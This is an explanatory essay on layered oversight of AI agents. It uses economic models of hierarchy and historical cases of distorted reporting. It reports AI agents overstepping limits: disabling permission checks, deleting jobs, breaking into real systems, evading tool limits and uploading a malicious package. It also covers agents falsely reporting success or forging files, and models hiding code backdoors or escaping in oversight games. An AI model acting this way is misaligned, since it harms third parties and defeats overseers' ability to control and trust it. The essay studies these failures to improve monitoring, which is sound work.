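Companies do not always publish figures for the whole path from monitor to person. GovAI notes that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged simulated attacks, but not how often those attacks then passed the later filters and reached a person. In the last row of the example, the monitor catches 90% of attacks, but the combined system passes only 36% on to a person.

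### When people dismiss a correct flag

People at the end of the chain can also make mistakes, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in its review of training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. A faulty environment can teach a model to cheat, for example by rewarding it for fooling the program that grades its work. Automated monitors check the environments, but a person has to decide what to do about each one the monitors flag.

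By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than this system could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process. During the pause it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and removed them until they were fixed. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

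Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers did this. Workload and habit may both have contributed. Someone who has rejected 100 false alarms in a row has some reason to expect the next flag to be false too. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and making the monitors more precise. More precise monitors would help with both workload and habit. Stricter criteria make it harder to dismiss a correct flag, but they probably make each decision take longer.

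### Agents that nobody was monitoring

A monitor can only judge the transcripts it receives. The August report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged or monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and these sub-agents were not monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs.

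People discovered the sub-agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but ai.rud.is notes that the company cannot confirm this without a record. Like the ruler in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, Anthropic had only the damage to judge by. If the agent had only read something it should not have, it might have left no visible sign.

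Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks. The August report still listed employees and sensitive work that the monitoring did not cover. By the end of that month, the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents that run on its strongest models.

Cybersecurity tests exposed another gap. An outside partner built exercises in which Claude was to break into a fictional target, and Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access. A configuration mistake gave it access anyway, and in four incidents Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic (2026) found three of these by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for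 METR, an independent evaluator. The first search had left out the group of transcripts that contained it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others of similar or greater severity. One person spending 20 minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed almost 1,500 working years.

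This is good evidence that filtering can find very rare events in an enormous collection. But the search had an advantage over everyday monitoring because Anthropic already knew what kind of incident it was looking for. The numbers also don't measure how many serious cases the first scan missed.

### The October 2026 disclosures

Anthropic disclosed more cases in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The company judged that the actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe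 than the break-ins during the cybersecurity tests.

In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and filled in the form as if it might know something about one of them. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator.

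Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the fake murder tip its AI model had sent them (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The interval was 81 days, going by the dates in Fortune's article. That includes both the time Anthropic took to find the action and the time it took to tell the people affected, and only the first reflects how well the monitoring worked. GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection, which would separate the two. A spam filter happened to limit the harm in this case, but if investigators had followed up the tip, a correct flag in October would have come too late to save them the work.

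### Reviewing and blocking

Most of the monitoring described so far is offline: the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. A real-time monitor checks each action before the software carries it out and can block it. Colonial governments used both kinds of control. Residents inspected a ruler's accounts and court records afterwards, but the British banned princes in advance from conducting their own foreign policy.

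Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic mainly reviewed its evaluations offline, running automated checks on a sample of transcripts after the tests were over, though it monitored some high-risk tests in real time. After the break-ins, it built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, to detect when an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use a similar monitor, which stops the run if the agent goes beyond the systems the exercise covers.

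Of the two methods, only blocking can prevent an irreversible action, but its false alarms are more disruptive. When an offline monitor wrongly flags a transcript, someone loses a few minutes, whereas a real-time monitor interrupts legitimate work. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions has a 39% chance of at least one mistaken block. If each block ends the task, the monitor will wrongly end more than a third of tasks that long. Developers can reduce this by limiting the monitor to a few dangerous kinds of action, but then it will let other kinds through.

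A real-time monitor also has to decide quickly, without knowing what the agent will do next. An offline monitor can read the whole transcript and see that a series of harmless-looking steps led to a bad outcome. OpenAI's system falls between the two because it can alert a person within 30 minutes, while the agent may still be working. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster monitoring could eventually let OpenAI check actions before they happen.

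Anthropic tested real-time and offline monitors on three of the four cybersecurity incidents. The new real-time monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three. A new offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning also caught two, but missed the most serious. In that incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model had written repeatedly that its environment was simulated, and the monitor concluded that the harm was not real. These results favour real-time blocking, but Anthropic built the new real-time monitors in response to these incidents, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

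Real-time blocking also changes which decisions people make. Anthropic uses Claude to review proposed code changes before they take effect, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal code review. By September there were more than 30,000 changes a day, which people could hardly have kept up with. A person may look into a change that Claude rejects, but changes it approves usually take effect without anyone having read them.

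## What each added layer gains and loses

At Anthropic, a flagged transcript passes through a monitor, a second filter and a summarising tool before a researcher reads it. Layers like these let a few people oversee far more work than they could read, but each layer can lose information. Economists have studied the same trade-off in large firms since the 1960s.

### Reach and loss

If every supervisor has *s* subordinates, a hierarchy with *n* layers below the person at the top has *s*^*n* workers in its bottom layer. When *s* is 10, four layers contain 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people, so one person directs 10,000 workers through 1,110 supervisors. A fifth layer would raise the number of workers to 100,000.

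The firm needs about one supervisor for every nine workers however large it grows, so the cost of managers does not limit its size. Oliver Williamson suggested that loss of control does. The model in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) assumes that each layer carries out only a fraction *a* of what the layer above intended. Instructions lose detail on the way down and reports lose it on the way up, even if everyone is honest. After *n* layers, *a*^*n* of the original intention survives. With *a* = 0.9 and four layers,

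0.9^4 ≈ 0.66,

so the 10,000 workers achieve what about 6,600 would if they did exactly what the top wanted. The result depends heavily on *a*:

| Share kept at each layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% |

Another layer still adds to total output, because it multiplies the workforce by ten and cuts the share of the intention that survives by only a tenth. But cost limits the number of layers. Suppose a worker who did everything as intended would produce twice what he costs, including his share of the supervisors' pay. At *a* = 0.9, a worker produces slightly more than he costs after six layers. After seven, only 48% of the intention survives, and the firm loses money on every worker.

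The fraction can differ between layers. In the earlier example of two AI filters, the monitor kept 90% of the bad transcripts and the second filter kept 40% of those, so people could see 36%. A perfect monitor would raise that to only 40%, while a second filter that kept 50% would raise it to 45%. Effort therefore usually does more good at the weakest layer.

A wider span also reduces the loss, because it takes fewer layers to reach the same number of workers. Two layers with a span of 100 can reach the same 10,000 workers, and they keep more of the intention than four layers of ten if each of the two keeps more than 81%. Few people could supervise 100 others that well, but a company can run as many copies of an AI monitor as it can pay for. OpenAI's system for its coding agents is wide and shallow, with one kind of monitor between the agents and the safety staff.

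### Effort that depends on being watched

Williamson took *a* as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, asked why people would do less than their supervisors wanted, and found that much depends on whether employees know when they are being watched. If they don't, the number of layers does not limit the size of the firm. An employee who may be checked at any moment will work if the likely penalty outweighs the effort. The same is true of his supervisor and everyone above, so slack does not build up from layer to layer.

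Employees who do know when someone is watching can work only at those times. Suppose each supervisor is watched half the time and works only then. He watches his own subordinates half as much as planned, they watch theirs even less, and the loss compounds much as it does in Williamson's formula. In this model, a manager's slack affects everyone below him, which is also a reason to pay senior managers more than equally able juniors. AI monitors aren't paid, but one that can tell a test from real work could likewise do its job only when it is being tested.

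Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined these models and let the firm choose its wages, the number of people each manager supervises and the number of layers. In the best arrangement, both pay and effort fall towards the bottom. If the hierarchy grows without better technology, the workers at the bottom put in less effort and earn less. The loss of effort is then greatest where people do the actual work, and a top manager who looks only at the next layer down will underestimate it.

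Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) offer a more pessimistic extension in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. They let the quality of communication between layers change over time, and argue from a simulation that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable and cannot recover. They call this a conjecture, and a simulation can show only that it is plausible under the simulation's assumptions. Random checks would not necessarily prevent the loss of control, because a supervisor who works hard can still misunderstand an instruction.

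### Passing up only the exceptions

In Williamson's firm, every task depends on every layer. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano described a different kind of hierarchy, in which workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the ones they cannot solve up to specialists. This saves money when it would cost too much to teach everyone everything or to find the right expert for each problem.

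Suppose that 1,000 workers each meet one problem a day and can solve 80% of them. The other 200 problems go to specialists who can handle 50 a day, so four specialists are enough. They solve 90% of what they receive and pass the remaining 20 to one expert. If the specialists had to check all 1,000 problems, the firm would need 20 of them. Fewer problems also pass through lossy layers. If each handover loses 10% of what matters, the average share kept is

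80% × 1 + 18% × 0.9 + 2% × 0.9² ≈ 98%,

compared with 81% if every problem went through both handovers. British rule in Nigeria had a similar division of labour, since customary courts heard most cases.

The calculation assumes that workers know which problems are too hard for them. A worker who mistakes a hard problem for an easy one will settle it, and nobody above will hear about it. This matters less when the alternative is to check a small random sample. If the expert read 20 of the 1,000 problems at random, he would see 2% of the hard ones on average, so he would see more of them by having workers refer hard problems to him, as long as they recognise more than 2%.

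But the average can hide a complete failure on one kind of problem. If workers never recognise that kind, the expert will never see it, whereas random checks would eventually find a case. An AI monitor can fail in this way even when it has the evidence. The Anthropic monitor that read about the malicious package on PyPI took the harm to be simulated, and so treated an exception as routine. Overseers can guard against this by spending part of their reading time on cases nobody flagged.

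Overseers may also need to check work at more than one level. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) analyses a learning system that sets itself goals and pursues them in smaller steps, supervised by people who can judge only short outputs. If people can give numerical scores, feedback on the small steps can be enough for the system to learn. If they can say only which of two outputs is better, the system needs feedback on the goals as well. A person who compares steps in pairs may therefore pick the better one every time and still learn too little about whether the plan makes sense.

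### Size and distance in Qing China

The Qing emperors governed China through provinces, circuits, prefectures and about 1,500 counties. Each county's magistrate collected taxes and judged disputes. He was an appointed official rather than a local ruler, so this was direct rule, but the emperor had the same difficulty finding out what he did. *Size and dynastic decline* (Sng, 2014) argues that this difficulty helped weaken the Chinese state before the nineteenth century.

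Magistrates added illegal surcharges to the official taxes. Peasants would revolt if the total became too heavy, so the emperor had to keep

official tax + surcharge ≤ what peasants would bear.

If peasants would bear at most 20% of their income in taxes and surcharges, and magistrates took 8%, the emperor could ask for only 12%. In Sng's model, a magistrate raises his surcharge until the extra income no longer justifies the extra risk of punishment. Where detection is harder, he takes more, so the emperor has to ask for less. Economic growth can make this worse, because the same surcharge rate brings in more money at the same risk.

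Distance made detection harder. Even an official report of the highest priority took 10 days to travel between Beijing and Shanghai. Sng's 2011 draft finds that in about 1820, prefectures farther from Beijing paid less land tax per head and had fewer counties for their area, after controlling for population density. The county pattern remained when Sng left out prefectures more than 2,000 kilometres from Beijing, about a third of the total. Distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, capitals of earlier dynasties, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the Qing had simply inherited the pattern.

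The number of counties hardly changed while the population tripled between 1650 and 1850, so the average magistrate was responsible for slightly over 100,000 people in 1700 and nearly 300,000 in 1850. Tax revenue was enough to feed and clothe 9.6% of the population in 1685, 5.4% in 1753 and 2.3% in 1848. According to one estimate that Sng cites, an average magistrate in the early nineteenth century took about 30,000 taels of silver a year beyond his legal pay, which was at most about 2,300. For all magistrates, that comes to 45 million taels, more than the roughly 40 million that reached the state. The estimate is uncertain because few magistrates can have kept honest accounts of this income.

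Harsher punishment was not an easy remedy, because the court often could not tell a fair charge from extortion. It had to let magistrates charge something for the cost of collecting taxes, and reasonable costs differed from place to place. Severe penalties would also have hit some honest magistrates, who then leave in Sng's model. Censors and other officials impeached more than 400 people for corruption between 1736 and 1795, but the state prosecuted very few of them.

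The evidence on distance is stronger than the evidence on decline over time. The land tax was a fixed sum of silver per plot, so for much of the eighteenth century inflation reduced its real value without any decision by the emperor. Sng considers this consistent with the model, but the decline would have been much the same if the emperor had disliked revising tax quotas for some other reason.

If Sng is right, a ruler who cannot check his agents asks less of them, and Williamson's formula does not include this loss. AI overseers cause a similar loss when they deny an agent tools it would have used properly, only because nobody could check how it used them.

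### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

In the human hierarchies, supervisors usually have more power than the people they supervise, and often more skill. In nested oversight, by contrast, a less capable but trusted AI model oversees a more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model more capable still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much control such a chain loses.

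They had 14 models play four games against one another. In each game, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini", named after the escape artist, from getting away with something. Every model played both roles and received a separate rating for each. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a Guard 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time.

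Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a curve with three parts. The rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line with general ability above some threshold, and goes flat again once the model plays as well as anyone can. A simple counting game showed all three parts. For the oversight games, they chose among simpler and fuller versions of the curve according to how well each fitted the data.

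| Game | The Houdini's aim | As general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being voted out by five villagers | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

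The last column gives the estimated success rate of a whole chain with the best number of steps, when the strongest model is 400 points of general ability above the first Guard.

The Debate result looks best but is close to chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. In the other games, a Guard that played at random would almost never win. In Debate, more capable judges did better on three of the four question sets, but on the fourth, neither side's ability made much difference.

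In Backdoor Code, the Houdini changed a Python program so that it still passed its tests but gave the wrong output for one chosen input. Stronger models succeeded more often because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the Guard's notice than weaker models' were. The steep Houdini curve may therefore level off when nearly every model can write a working backdoor, unless stronger models also become better at hiding them.

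Wargames is the least direct of the tests. The two models sent plans to a third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated five fictional months and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result depends on its judgment of how convincing the plans were. The findings also differ between versions of the research. In the researchers' summary of an earlier version, Houdinis improved with general ability in this game too, though more slowly than Guards.

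### How many steps to use

More steps make each contest more even, because each Guard faces a model only slightly stronger than itself. But the chain has to succeed at every step, so each addition is also another chance to fail. In the simplest case, where Guards and Houdinis improve at the same rate as general ability, a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds with probability

*p*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *h*)/400)]^(−*n*),

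where *D* is the total gap in general ability and *h* is the Guard's head start, meaning its rating advantage when the two models are equally capable. For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | No head start | Head start of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Extra steps only do harm unless the game favours the Guard. When it does, they help up to a certain number, which is higher when the gap is larger. With a gap of 1,000 points and the same 400-point head start, five steps raise the chance of success from 3% to 25%.

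Engels and colleagues found that in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap, because Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, the Houdinis have overtaken the Guards, and a single step is best again.

The formula has the same structure as Williamson's, except that the share kept at each step depends on the gap between the two models. To keep 90% at each of four steps, every Guard would have to be about 380 points better than its Houdini at the game they are playing. Repeated use makes the requirement stricter. If a company runs a chain once a month with a 1% chance of failure each time, and one failure means permanent loss of control, its chance of still having control falls to half in under six years.

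### Independent steps and measurable skill

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. This assumption matters less when each step is reliable. Four independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed 66% of the time. If their failures always coincide, perhaps because the models share a blind spot, the figure rises to 90%. If their failures never coincide, it falls to 60%. With two steps at 50%, the range is wider, from zero to 50%.

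More seriously, the probabilities for the single steps may be wrong. Engels and colleagues measured how Guards that were trying to win performed against Houdinis that had been prompted to misbehave. In a real chain, the Guard at the second step is the model that the first Guard approved. If that approval was a mistake, the new Guard may not try to stop any misbehaviour. The formula counts such a chain as a failure, but the overseers might still receive favourable reports from every later step.

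The success rates are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no pair in the experiment was 400 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. They show how quickly a small loss at each step can compound, but they are weak evidence for the exact odds in any system a company would use today.

Finally, a rating can only be calculated from games whose winner is known. Engels and colleagues knew which programs contained a backdoor, so they could tell who won each game. But overseers who ask an AI model whether a line of research is worth pursuing may not learn whether its answer was right for years, if ever.

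### A layer that adds no judgement

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to test this kind of judgement in *TASTE* by comparing AI models with experts. They asked experienced researchers to choose between proposals for AI safety experiments. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The test kept only the judgements in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. An experienced researcher would agree with the answer key on an estimated 77% of these pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

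With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 attempts, so Fable 5's result is close to the limit of what luck would usually produce. With 400 pairs, the range would narrow to about 45% to 55%, and a score of 60% would be clear evidence of some judgement.

Suppose a company has to choose the better proposal in each of 1,000 pairs. Coin flips would match the experts' preferences in 500 pairs, a model as good as Fable 5 in 600, and an experienced researcher in 770. The model would provide a little over a third of the researcher's improvement over chance. A layer of models that performed at chance would add only cost and delay. It could even do harm if the people above it mistook its choices for expert advice and stopped reading the proposals it rejected.

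The answer key is a matter of opinion. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered view. Experts can also agree on a proposal that later fails. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the role of luck by using a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels also come from human judgement, in the form of conference reviewers' soundness scores. Baig and colleagues deliberately chose a task without a firm answer, because automating safety research would require models to do many such tasks well.

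AI models have done better at safety research when they could measure their success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks already measured, including deception and excessive flattery. Their best methods reduced the failures significantly. The agents could try an idea and look at the score, so they did not need good taste to find these methods. The overseers could also check the score without asking another model for its opinion.

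## How reports are distorted on the way up

Williamson's model combines everything that goes wrong between two layers into a single fraction. That fraction can cover three processes: compression, which shortens a report and drops detail; selection, which holds back bad news and passes on the rest; and falsification, which adds something untrue.

Suppose an agent has to move 10,000 customer records to a new database. It moves 9,940, loses 60 and switches off the nightly backup to save time. Its overseer might receive any of these reports:

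| Process | What the overseer reads | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | "Moved the records, with minor errors." | Asking for details |
| Selection | "Moved 9,940 records. The other 60 failed." | Asking about the backup, which the report does not mention |
| Falsification | "Moved and checked all 10,000 records." | Comparing the report with the database |

The compressed report is vague, so the overseer can see there is more to ask. What the selective report includes is precise and accurate, but nothing in it would prompt the overseer to ask about backups. An overseer who judged the three reports by how clear and complete they seemed would probably trust the false one most.

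### Summaries of summaries

Some compression is unavoidable, since a report as long as the work would save nobody any time. If three layers each cut the text to a tenth, 100,000 words become 100. A fact reaches the overseer only if every summariser sees that it matters, and a summariser with one small part of the work may have no way to tell. Suppose 50 agents each make one odd request to the same server. A monitor that summarises each run separately can reasonably leave out the odd request each time, so the overseer never learns that there were 50.

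Text can also degrade when nobody is trying to shorten it. For *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had language models repeatedly translate English text into other languages and back. Errors built up along the chain, and how much depended on the languages and the chain's complexity. More careful prompting slowed the loss but did not stop it. Summaries probably lose more per step than translations do, because summarising requires leaving something out.

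### British India before 1857

Governments that rule through intermediaries also let them decide much of what gets reported. C. A. Bayly's *Empire and Information* (1996) examines how the British learned what was happening in India between about 1780 and 1870. The East India Company took over much of an existing system for gathering news. The Company relied on runners who carried messages and also spied, newswriters who reported from princely courts, and munshis (secretaries) who handled Persian correspondence and explained local politics. These people decided what was worth reporting, and few British officials knew enough to notice when something was left out.

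In Bayly's account, by the 1830s the government was collecting more maps, surveys and statistics, but its officers had fewer close personal ties with Indians and it had a weaker sense of Indian opinion. A survey could show how much land a village farmed and what tax it owed, but not what its people were angry about.

Some warnings did arrive before the rebellion of 1857. Early that year, watchmen passed chapatis, a flat bread, from one village to the next across northern India. Officials reported this but could not agree on what it meant. The Company's Indian soldiers objected that the grease on new rifle cartridges contained cow and pig fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. The government heard of this in January and let the soldiers use their own grease, but the suspicion kept spreading. Hugh Gough, a young officer at Meerut, later wrote that an Indian officer had told him on 9 May that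 the troops would mutiny the next day. Gough's colonel and brigadier dismissed the warning. The mutiny began on 10 May, and the rebels entered Delhi the following morning.

Better reporting alone would not have been enough, because the officers who received Gough's message did not believe it. They resemble the reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were, since officials often heard alarming rumours that came to nothing. Bayly also describes the opposite error, an information panic, in which officials who knew little about a group could greatly exaggerate the danger it posed.

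### The 1958 grain reports

Chinese officials falsified the grain statistics for 1958, and later figures show by how much. They worked in a party bureaucracy rather than under indirect rule, but their superiors depended on them for information in much the same way.

The Great Leap Forward was a campaign to transform the Chinese economy within a few years. Party leaders called for enormous harvests, newspapers praised the places that announced them, and officials who expressed doubt risked being denounced. In August 1958 the *People's Daily* reported a rice yield in Macheng county of about 277 tonnes per hectare, more than ten times what the best farms achieve today. Local officials staged such results by moving plants from many fields into one.

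The government announced a national harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly double the 195 million of 1957. In August 1959 it cut the figure to 250 million, and Chinese statisticians later settled on about 200 million. No single layer had to invent most of the excess. If a report passed through four layers and each raised the figure by 17%, then

200 million × 1.17^4 ≈ 375 million.

The Chinese state based its grain purchases on the reported harvests. In 1959 it took 67 million tonnes. That was a quarter of the 270 million it announced, about the same share as in 1957, but 40% of the actual harvest of 170 million. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. The false reports were one of several causes. The state had also moved farm workers into steelmaking and construction and imposed harmful farming methods.

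The inflated figures made accurate reports harder to believe. When villages said in early 1959 that they had no more grain to sell, Mao and other leaders concluded that peasants were hiding grain, and officials searched for it.

### Rewarding agreement

Chinese officials had reason to fear punishment, but Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that reports can lose information even when nobody is frightened or malicious. In the model, an employer wants an employee to investigate something but cannot see how hard he works, and nobody will learn the true answer in time to judge him by it. She has only a rough estimate, so she pays him more the closer his report comes to it. Careful work should usually bring him closer to the truth, and so to her estimate, but he can also earn the money by finding out what she thinks and matching his report to it.

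Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* restates the model in a form simple enough to work through. Suppose an inspector's survey suggests that a district's harvest is 100,000 tonnes, with a typical error *s* of 10,000. His superior has her own estimate, with a typical error *b* of 20,000. He has heard that she expects about 130,000 tonnes, and what he has heard has a typical error *h* of 10,000.

The report likely to come closest to her estimate is a weighted average of the two figures. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, and there is no other evidence about the harvest, the weight on what he has heard is

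*w* = (*s*² + *b*²) / (*s*² + *b*² + *h*²) = (100 + 400) / (100 + 400 + 100) = 5/6,

with the errors in thousands of tonnes. He therefore reports 125,000 tonnes, although his survey found 100,000. He may not think of this as lying. His pay depends on predicting her opinion, and 125,000 is his best prediction.

The superior loses nearly all the benefit of the survey. If the inspector reported his own finding and she combined it with her estimate as well as possible, her typical error would fall from 20,000 tonnes to about 9,000. With the distorted report, it falls only to about 19,000, even if she knows exactly how he arrived at it. If she doesn't know, she will also become more confident, because the report looks like an independent survey that agrees with her. An inspector who knew her estimate exactly would report the same figure.

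Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up this kind of incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied that the right contract can secure both effort and honesty. The loss therefore comes from how the employer rewards agreement, and is not inevitable when work is judged subjectively. It is less clear whether many employers could write such a contract.

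*Why Yes Men*, a post on Overcoming Bias, objects that a superior in the situation Prendergast describes should hide her opinion until the report is in, whereas real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs. It offers one possible reason, which is that most bosses have bosses too, who may take disagreement from a manager's subordinates as a sign that the manager is incompetent. Middle managers then benefit from visible agreement, whether or not it is informed.

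A developer can create the same incentive by rewarding a monitor for matching a human reviewer's verdicts. If the monitor's instructions reveal what the reviewer expects, for example by asking it to confirm that a run was safe, the monitor can score well without reading the run carefully.

### When the two sides want slightly different things

Selection can also come from a small difference in interests. McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, links Prendergast's argument to a 1982 model by economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which one side knows the facts and sends a message that the other side acts on. The further apart their preferences are, the less precise the messages can be.

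Suppose the trouble in a district can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The ruler wants his response to match the level of trouble. The local official wants a response 10 points weaker, and the ruler knows it. The ruler then can't rely on exact figures from the official. If he believed them, the official would report 10 points too low, and if he corrected for that, the official would go lower still.

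In the most informative arrangement that neither the ruler nor the official has a reason to abandon, the official reports "quiet" when the trouble is below 70 and "serious" when it is above. The ruler responds at the middle of the reported range, either 35 or 85. At exactly 70 the official wants a response of 60, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to move the boundary. He therefore sends the same report for a district at 69 as for one at 5. If he wanted a response 25 points weaker than the ruler did, the ruler could learn nothing from his reports.

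In this arrangement the official never sends a false message, and the ruler understands exactly what each message means. McEntire's real example of withheld bad news is Nokia, whose middle managers knew that the company's phone software was failing but sent optimistic reports. Such cases are consistent with the theory but don't test it, because fear or wishful thinking could produce the same reports.

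### Agents that report work they have not done

AI agents can misreport their work even though they have no careers to protect. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as requested, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The instructions never encouraged the models to lie. The researchers counted a run as upward deception if it failed but the final report implied success.

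| Obstacle | Failure counted | Average across models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the file | Answers without reporting this | 62.5% |
| The file does not contain what the task needs | Answers without reporting this | 76.4% |
| The agent cannot open the file, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading a document | Does not report the failed download | 72.0% |
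| The document does not exist | Does not report the failed download | 60.7% |

When the document did not exist, the agents invented it and saved it under the requested name in 45% of runs on average. Whenever GPT-5 did this, it labelled the file as synthetic. Guo and colleagues attribute the labelling to OpenAI's specific work against deception. But even GPT-5 left the failure out of its report in 72.5% of the tasks with no download tool.

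The definition would also cover an agent that overlooked an error message, because it does not require an intention to deceive. In some logs, though, the agent is unlikely to have missed the problem. One agent that had to look up a dose of the drug Xarelto recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose. Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours answers that look helpful and complete, while error messages often include no clear instruction to stop. Another weakness is that GPT-5 judged all the answers, including its own.

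Ordinary instructions, such as requiring the answer to be one letter from a list, made the problem worse. Many tasks had a fixed format like this. When Guo and colleagues removed the requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5%, and from 87.5% to 52.5%. A format with no room for "I could not open the file" makes selective reporting more likely even when no one has anything to hide. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but the three models still misreported between 25% and 50% of the tasks on which the researchers tried this.

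In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test on newer models. They made 477 versions of 257 everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, each with some added pressure. For example, a message from someone in authority might contradict the user, or a file might be corrupt. Nine models attempted each version. A judge model then compared what each agent told the user with what it had seen and done up to that point, and did not count failures that the agent reported honestly.

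Among runs on which the judge reached a firm verdict, the share with a misleading report ranged from none of 472 for Claude Opus 5 to 114 of 459, or 25%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge reached no firm verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs, so that model's low rate of 1.7% is less certain than the others. Although Claude Opus 5 had no misleading reports, its true rate on comparable runs could still be as high as about 0.6%.

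Across all nine models, the judge classified 414 misleading runs by type. About 83% were falsification, 17% were concealment (a form of selection), and only two runs were equivocation, or evasive wording. In a typical falsification, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of searches, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone. In one case of concealment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist but, after a notice threatened its future eligibility, abandoned the removals the user had also requested. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Concealment may be more common than these figures suggest, because a judge has to notice what is missing from the report to detect it.

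Zhang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to forward a return label to the user's friend but could not read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported success. An agent that reported the problem instead scored lower on task completion. Training agents on that score would reward forging the label.

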